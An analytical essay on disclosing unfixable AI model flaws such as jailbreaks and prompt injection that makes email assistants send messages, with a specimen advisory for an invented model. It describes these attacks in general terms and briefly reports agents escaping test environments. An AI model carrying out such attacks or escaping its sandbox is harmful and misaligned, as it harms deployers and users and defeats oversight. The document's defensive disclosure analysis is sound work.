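In April 2024 Anthropic published a jailbreak of its own models after telling researchers at universities and competing companies. It said it went public because it wanted developers to share such findings, expected others to discover the technique, and did not think the models of the time could do catastrophic harm. One mitigation had cut the technique's success rate from 61% to 2% in a test. A simpler remedy would have blocked it completely, but would also have removed a feature that customers valued.

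Microsoft did something similar in June 2024 with a jailbreak that worked on models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere. It informed the other developers first and added filters to the models it manages on its Azure cloud platform. Azure's customers had some protection without knowing about the technique, as Cloudflare's customers did during React2Shell. When Microsoft published the technique, it included advice on filtering and monitoring for people building on these models. Deployers elsewhere received that advice on the same day as the public.

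An outside coordinator, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), has also tried warning developers before publishing. Its note *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques from different reporters. One affected eight services and the other seven, with almost the same wording working on each. CERT/CC first contacted developers on 6 March 2025 and published on 25 April, 50 days later, but some developers had less notice.

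| Developer | Told on | Days before publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |

Microsoft's Copilot is among the affected services, but the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) does not list Microsoft among the companies it notified. DeepSeek described the finding as a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. That fairly describes a weakness with no fix date, since no single change would count as fixing it. CERT/CC says that various vendors provided statements and altered their services, but its note includes only DeepSeek's statement, so an outsider cannot tell which services still had the problem on publication day.

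CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, but more worrying because they affected so many services. It described them in general terms without printing a working prompt. Its note gives no advice to businesses that had built these models into their products, and lists no deployers among those notified. Leaving deployers out may have been sensible, since they can do little about a jailbreak, but it would be a poor approach to prompt injection.

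Later arrangements still centre on developers and governments. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is between developers. Anthropic presents its severity scale as a way for developers and governments to discuss risk in consistent terms, and has also promised to give US officials its threat reports before publishing them. Outside evaluators make similar choices. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers flaws that Transluce finds when it evaluates AI systems, gives developers advance notice of what it calls security vulnerabilities. It defines these as having a specific technical fix that is feasible to implement, yet it includes universal jailbreaks among them. The definition makes sense if notice is meant to let somebody repair the flaw, but it fits universal jailbreaks badly, since Anthropic and CNAS both expect them to recur.

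No developer appears to run a standing list that warns deployers about unfixed weaknesses in its models before it tells the public. vLLM's list covers the software that runs models rather than the models themselves. Large customers may have private arrangements with their suppliers that outsiders would not necessarily hear about.

### Three policies for a weakness that stays

Suppose the developer in the earlier examples cannot reliably block the text that takes over email assistants. It retrains the model, but within a week a reworded version of the text works. The developer could adopt one of the following policies.

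**Publishing on a fixed date** means that the developer, or the researcher who reported the weakness, chooses a day and publishes then, even if no mitigation has worked. CERT/CC usually allows 45 days, and it published its jailbreak note after about that long. A fixed date prevents the developer from postponing publication indefinitely and gives its engineers a deadline. But it may give attackers a working text while deployers are still only partly protected. For email assistants, precautions might prevent 70% of the harm. The table above would then put the best date at about two months for a hard technique and less than a week for an easy one, so one fixed period cannot suit both. It would be better to set the date according to how the finder got the technique, and to allow earlier publication if attackers start using it.

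**The developer can describe the flaw publicly but withhold the working prompts.** For example, it could announce that planted text can make an email assistant send messages, name the affected models and recommend precautions, without publishing the text. Deployers need little more than that. CNAS makes a similar distinction in its proposed severity scale, where an openly published technique counts as less widespread than an openly published prompt. Suppose attackers working from the description alone can do a fifth of the harm they could do with the text. For a hard technique against which precautions prevent 70% of the harm, publication then starts to do less harm than secrecy after about two weeks instead of two months.

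But if a developer withholds the text, deployers can't test whether their precautions work, and outside researchers can't check the developer's account of how serious the weakness is. Solar Designer made this argument for publishing exploits on the Linux list. The developer could give the text to a few independent testers and publish their results. It should also expect some attackers to reconstruct the text, as one apparently did with the React exploit after AWS published its firewall rules. The fifth in the example is a guess, and for some jailbreaks a clear description may be almost as useful to attackers as the prompt.

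A developer can keep a standing private channel that sends registered deployers mitigation instructions, such as "make assistants ask before sending messages", without describing the attack technique. Attackers would learn little from a leaked instruction, so the channel could have many more members than a pre-notification list. In the earlier model, a deployer was worth including only if it served at least about 0.5% of users. If a leaked instruction enables only a tenth of the harm that full details would, that threshold falls below 0.1%, which would let in many hospitals and small software firms.

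However, deployers may ignore an instruction that makes them give up a useful feature if they aren't told why. The private channel also has no natural end, so people outside it may stay uninformed for years, and end users would never learn why their assistant had changed. A developer could even cite the channel as proof of openness while telling the public nothing.

| Policy | Who can take precautions | What attackers get | When it works badly |
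|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date, full publication | Everyone, from that date | The working text | Deployers have no effective precaution yet |
| Description without the prompts | Everyone, sooner | A hint, or more if the technique is simple | Deployers need the text to test their defences |
| Private channel on mitigations | Registered deployers, at once | Very little | The developer never follows it with a public notice |

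For the email assistants, combining the policies is probably best. The developer could send the instruction through the channel immediately and publish the description, without the text, on a fixed date no more than two weeks later. A two-week delay makes sense only if the technique is hard to find. If an automated tool found it in an afternoon, the developer should publish the description within a day.

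A jailbreak of a hosted model needs different treatment, because privately warning deployers would achieve almost nothing. The developer should warn rival developers whose models are open to the same technique, and set a date for describing it publicly. It can withhold the working prompts until attackers could get equivalent help elsewhere.

The developer of an open-weight model gains less by delaying a public advisory, because it cannot block the triggering text on existing copies. A private warning would also miss many of the deployers at risk. If the weakness is a prompt injection, an early public description with precautions is the only warning most of them could receive.

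Somebody still has to set the dates, and a developer with an unfixable weakness has reasons to choose late ones. CNAS proposes a government process for authorising publication, which would take the decision away from the developer. But the National Security Agency, which would help to run the process, also gathers intelligence by exploiting flaws in other people's systems, so it might sometimes prefer secrecy. A researcher can avoid depending on either of them by giving the developer a final date when reporting the weakness.

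## Publishing the advisory and reaching everyone else

Most deployers first hear of the flaw when the advisory is published, and many of them have no security staff. The advisory should let them tell within a few minutes whether the flaw affects them and what to do about it.

### What an advisory should contain

Naming the affected product is harder for a model than for a program, because one name can cover several versions, offered through a website, a programming interface (API) or another company's product. Longpre and colleagues found that most forms for reporting flaws identify the model only by name. If an advisory did the same, many deployers would not know whether the flaw affected them, so it should list which versions and access routes are affected and which are safe.

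The severity rating should help a reader decide how quickly to act. OpenSSL's *Security Policy* advises users to install fixes for critical and high-severity flaws as soon as possible, and to schedule the rest "without undue haste". OpenSSL does not use the industry's standard numerical score, because people use its encryption library in too many ways for one score to fit them all. AI models also have many uses. Anthropic's severity scale measures what an attacker gains from a jailbreak, which helps a developer set its own priorities but is of little help to a hospital judging the risk to its email assistant. An advisory could instead give one rating for assistants that can send messages and another for those that can't.

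Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 bypass is an example of what developers publish now. Anthropic said who found the technique, what it made the model do and how the new classifier changed the results. It also warned that the classifier would block more harmless coding requests, which was probably the most useful information for a deployer. But it put this in a long post about policy, and gave no date for publishing the technique.

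The specimen below is for an invented model, Lumen 4, with the flaw in email assistants that earlier examples used.

> **Notice 7: Planted text can make Lumen 4 send emails without the user's consent** (published 10 March, 14:00 GMT; next update 17 March). The flaw affects Lumen 4.1 and 4.2 through our API, through cloud platforms that resell them, and in other companies' products. Lumen Open, our downloadable model, has the same weakness, and we cannot change copies you already have. The Lumen website is not affected because the model cannot send email there. The severity is high if your assistant reads messages from strangers and can send messages, and low if it can only reply to its own user. We found no attacks in 30 days of our own records, which do not cover downloaded copies, and as far as we know, nobody has published the planted text. We recommend that you set your assistant today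 to ask a person before it sends anything, or turn off sending if it has no such setting. If another company supplies your assistant, we recommend forwarding this notice and asking whether the product uses an affected model. We also recommend then checking the sent folder since 1 March for messages that nobody remembers writing. Since 9 March our servers have blocked the wording we know about, so you have nothing to install, but attackers may find other wording, so we recommend keeping the approval step. We are withholding the planted text from the public, but two outside laboratories have it and will publish their test results on 24 March. On 10 June we will publish the text or explain here why we have not. A university researcher reported the flaw to us on 20 February, and four cloud platforms and two makers of email assistants have known about it since 8 March. Our website gives their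 names and our reasons for choosing them.

The request to forward the notice matters because a small firm may not know which model its supplier uses. The line about whether the text is already public gives information that flaw recipients and coordinators told Longpre and colleagues was critical for setting priorities. Of the reporting forms in their survey, only CERT/CC's and Google's included this question.

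Naming the organizations that had early warning lets other deployers question how they were chosen. It also makes it harder for a named company to present its head start as better engineering. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the security company Akamai has complained that some firms with early notice of Heartbleed advertised that they were already safe while Linux distributions were caught unprepared. Akamai itself had three days' notice.

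### Between the private list and the full account

A developer can take several steps between warning its list and publishing everything.

| Step | Whom it helps | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Announce only that a notice is coming, and when | Deployers with few staff, who can keep someone free that day | That a flaw exists, and when attackers should be ready |
| Send all customers the mitigation without the explanation | Customers willing to follow an instruction on trust | Roughly where the flaw lies |
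| Publish the advisory but withhold the working text | Everyone who can take precautions, customer or not | Enough for some attackers to rebuild the attack |
| Publish the working text later | Researchers, and deployers testing their defences | The attack itself |

OpenSSL combines a private list with a public announcement. About two weeks before a release that fixes a flaw of moderate or higher severity, it sends details and patches to makers of operating systems and certain other organisations, which may include its commercial partners. About a week before the release, it announces only the date, time and severity on an open mailing list.

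On 25 October 2022, Koci announced in *Forthcoming OpenSSL Releases* (2022) that OpenSSL 3.0.7, due on 1 November between 13:00 and 17:00 UTC, would fix a critical flaw. By the day of release, OpenSSL had lowered the rating to high. Administrators who had cleared their afternoon lost little, but after several such alarms they might stop doing so. A developer that announces a flaw's severity early has to commit to a rating before it has finished its analysis.

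An announcement with too little detail is also hard to plan around. Böck (2015), in *On release pre announcements*, asked OpenSSL to give an hour and a time zone. He also wanted another severity level, because one earlier release had used "high" both for a flaw that could probably crash a server and for one that affected only badly configured systems. OpenSSL's present policy includes the time of release and a separate critical level. Bagnall (2019), in *Security release pre-announcement messages*, quotes a notice from the developers of Samba, a file-sharing program, that gave the date and asked administrators to make sure their servers would be updated soon afterwards.

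A model developer should probably reveal even less about the flaw than OpenSSL does. OpenSSL is a large library, so its name gives attackers little help. But a notice that "a flaw in email assistants" will become public on Wednesday would let attackers aim their automated tools at email assistants before then. The developer could name only the model and when the advisory will be published. Xen similarly allows its members to announce an issue's number and date. If a technique is easy to find, a week's notice is too long, and a day might be enough for a small firm to arrange cover. If the developer can block a jailbreak on its own servers and deployers have nothing to do, there is little reason to announce a date.

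Akamai's advice for handling a flaw is to "protect first, publish second": install filters, tell customers privately, and wait for the official advisory before writing about it. In October 2026 a flaw called php2shell leaked onto the forum Hacker News a day early. Hackaday reports that Akamai objected mainly to the race that followed, as security companies and researchers tried to confirm the flaw and publish first. One researcher published a reconstruction before a patch existed, and attack attempts began before most administrators knew they had anything to fix. Akamai sells such filters, and the damage from the race is unclear because nobody had demonstrated a complete attack with php2shell by the end of October. Protecting customers before publishing still seems right, because a filter can protect a customer who doesn't know why it is there.

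The developer of a hosted model can sometimes apply the mitigation itself, for instance by having its own email tool require approval by default before sending. That protects customers who never read notices. Anthropic has similarly promised to start mitigating the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. But an unexplained change can break a customer's product. A start-up whose assistant stops sending messages overnight may spend the morning looking for a bug in its own code, so even a developer that isn't ready to explain a mitigation should tell customers that the change is deliberate and when an explanation will follow.

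Instructions also need a rule about who may pass them on. Security teams often use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels with no legal force. RED restricts a message to named recipients, AMBER lets an organisation share it with clients who need to know, GREEN lets it circulate in a trusted community, and CLEAR lets anyone have it. A developer could mark "make the assistant ask before sending" as CLEAR, so that a software supplier can forward the instruction to all its hospital customers, and mark the explanation AMBER until publication.

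Some flaws need none of these steps. OpenSSL fixes low-severity flaws in public and lists them in a weekly summary, while moderate ones usually wait for the next scheduled release. A model developer could publish a similar weekly list of the minor jailbreaks it has blocked. If users then complained of new refusals, deployers would know that the classifier had changed.

Publishing the working text is the last step and the hardest to schedule. The Linux list's policy is to have exploits published soon after the advisory, but a text that still works against a model may be dangerous for much longer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, while letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. In the specimen, the developer commits only to publish the text by 10 June or explain why it hasn't, which is about as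 much as it could honestly promise.

### How AI flaws reach the public now

Whether the public hears about a flaw depends a good deal on where the finder reports it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, public coordinators such as CERT/CC, and databases of AI incidents. Eight coordinate with other organisations after receiving a report, nine allow public disclosure, and only three let the reporter stay anonymous. Many AI researchers did not know which channels existed or applied to their findings.

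The figures cover what the systems permit, which may differ greatly from what happens in practice. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. They attribute this partly to competition, since a company that learns of a flaw in its own model may see no reason to help a rival.

Their routing tool, FLARE-AI, is designed to save the finder from filling in many forms. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool stops reports of that material and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because merely possessing the evidence may be a crime. For other flaws, the answers determine which further questions appear. Only six of as many as 30 questions are compulsory.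 The tool then produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients based on the model named. The finder can download the report or send it to dozens of developers, agencies, databases and coordinators at once.

FLARE-AI keeps no copy of the reports, so there is no central store for an attacker to steal. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found, and their difficulties led to changes in the form. This is evidence that the form is usable, but nobody has yet shown that it gets more flaws to the right people. The recipients do not include deployers. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through retrained models and products built on an API, which are the ones a small app maker would most want to hear about.

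Some finders can't tell the public about a flaw because they have signed a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise the use of these agreements in bug bounties. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and researchers must be accepted and sign such an agreement to take part. OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and Anthropic's still applies after the flaw is fixed. Researchers who refuse to sign have no safe place to report the jailbreak, and some post their findings on social media instead.

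Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing such a jailbreak before the developer blocks it could help someone cause serious harm. They object that the agreements have no end date, whereas a traditional embargo lasted a few months and let finders warn other affected companies in the meantime. They also suspect that developers fear lawsuits, because a record of a reported danger could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. Both men have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper's own report to xAI went unanswered and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers. But the wording of the agreements supports their main complaint.

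Google thinks a disclosure programme doesn't suit jailbreaks because they need long-term work, so it directs people to the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them. One lets a user give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, and another is a form for unlawful content. Neither had room to explain the method, and Google didn't promise a response through either. According to Longpre and colleagues, three of Google's four categories of prompt attack qualify for its bounty programme, while objectionable content goes to other channels. The need for long-term work may explain why Google won't promise a quick fix, but it doesn't explain why a person reporting a dangerous technique should get no reply.

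Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to take over most of this work. It would accept reports all year, verify who submits them, and grade each report on a scale that all the leading developers had helped write. It would also help developers share training data for their classifiers. When the embargo ended, it would help finders publish under their own names and pay them from a fund the developers contributed to. It would publish how often each model was jailbroken, how severely, and how long the fix took, so that a hospital could compare suppliers without seeing any prompts. The developers would be paying for the body that grades them, which is an obvious weakness. Deployers would also learn of a flaw only after the embargo, which suits jailbreaks better than prompt injections.

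Even without such a body, developers have announced some fixes to AI agents. In June 2025 Microsoft published a record, CVE-2025-32711, of a flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant. A planted email could make the assistant pass a company's internal data to an outsider. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its own servers and told customers they didn't need to do anything. That August the maker of Cursor published CVE-2025-54135, a record of a flaw that let planted text run commands on a programmer's computer. Users had to install a new version to get the fix. OpenAI also listed precautions for users in its account of attacks on its Atlas browser agent.

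These cases show only that some developers publish. Outsiders may be unable to detect an unannounced change to a hosted model, so nobody can say how many fixes went unreported. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, OpenAI and other companies often took weeks or months to disclose that agents had escaped their test environments, and sometimes did so only after independent researchers had discovered the incidents.

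### Who could run a list neutrally

A developer that runs its own early-warning list decides which competitors' customers to protect. A neutral operator would not sell models or benefit from unfixed flaws, and would have enough staff to respond at night. Four existing or planned arrangements might take on some of this work. The table shows their status in late November 2026.

| Arrangement | State | Does it cover model flaws? | Place for small deployers |
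|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | In force between member developers | Yes | None |
| US AI information-sharing centre | Planned since July 2025, with no sign that it has opened | It would cover threats to AI security | Undecided |
| Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse | Open since July 2026, voluntary | Its founding order mentions only software vulnerabilities | No published way to join |
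| CERT/CC | Open to reports from anyone | Sometimes | They can report flaws and read its public notes |

The Forum's agreement covers the right kind of flaw, but its members are the companies whose models have the flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask these companies to publish how much they use the agreement. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the members exchange jailbreaks every week or hardly ever. Even frequent exchanges would help a small deployer only indirectly, when a developer blocked a technique that a rival had reported.

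The planned US information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI has made little visible progress. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked the Department of Homeland Security and two other bodies to set it up. Companies already exchange security warnings through ISACs for their industries. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA told reporters that talks were continuing and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). IT-ISAC, the centre for technology companies, had already argued for using existing ISACs in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. An apparently private body that calls itself the AI-ISAC, which held a launch webinar in October 2025, is separate from the government's project.

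The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse that would coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, check the findings and help distribute patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure were to help voluntarily. The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle and said that it was already taking in vulnerabilities. CNN's Hadas Gold (2026) reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that officials would not name the participating companies. Anthropic has promised to take part. A bug in vLLM would fit the order's wording, but a jailbreak or a prompt injection technique would not, unless officials read "software vulnerabilities" broadly.

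The order directs CISA to make security tools easier to obtain for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, but it does not make them members of the clearinghouse. Shortly after the launch, Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) noted that it was still unclear how private companies would join or what rules would govern the information. A community bank may receive a patch sooner because of Gold Eagle even if it does not take part.

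Specialists disagree about whether Gold Eagle is needed. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor says industry is already doing the job well and Congress gave the public role to CISA. Katie Moussouris, who defended the Fable 5 prompts, sees real value in an office that checks reports, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected, but she doubts the Treasury has the relationships to run one. Dan Lorenc of the software security firm Chainguard thinks telling people about a flaw and what they can do is an important job for government. This is the service a small deployer needs most, and it requires no secret list.

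Reports reach Gold Eagle through VINCE, CERT/CC's system for coordinating disclosures. FLARE-AI can also send reports to CERT/CC, so the same analysts may handle both software bugs and model flaws. CERT/CC seems the best candidate for neutral operator. It has coordinated disclosures for decades, sells no models and has already published a note on jailbreaks that affected several companies. However, it depends on federal money, and Moussouris says it lacks the analysts for a programme of Gold Eagle's size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She also warns that storing details of so many unpatched flaws in one place would attract thieves. CERT/CC could reduce that risk by holding the membership records and deciding on applications while developers kept the technical details, though it would still need more staff.

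CISA is short-staffed. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that the agency lost about a third of its workforce, has since added more than 200 people and expects to add over 400 more.

Industry centres such as Health-ISAC might be better at reaching small deployers, since a hospital is more likely to act on a message from an organisation it already knows. But companies may hesitate to send information back. The government has set up a new council on threats to critical infrastructure, but according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the charter omits the legal protection that the previous council gave participants. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects some defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules, is due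 to expire in December. A hospital that searches its assistant's mail for planted text and shares what it finds with other hospitals may be relying on that protection.
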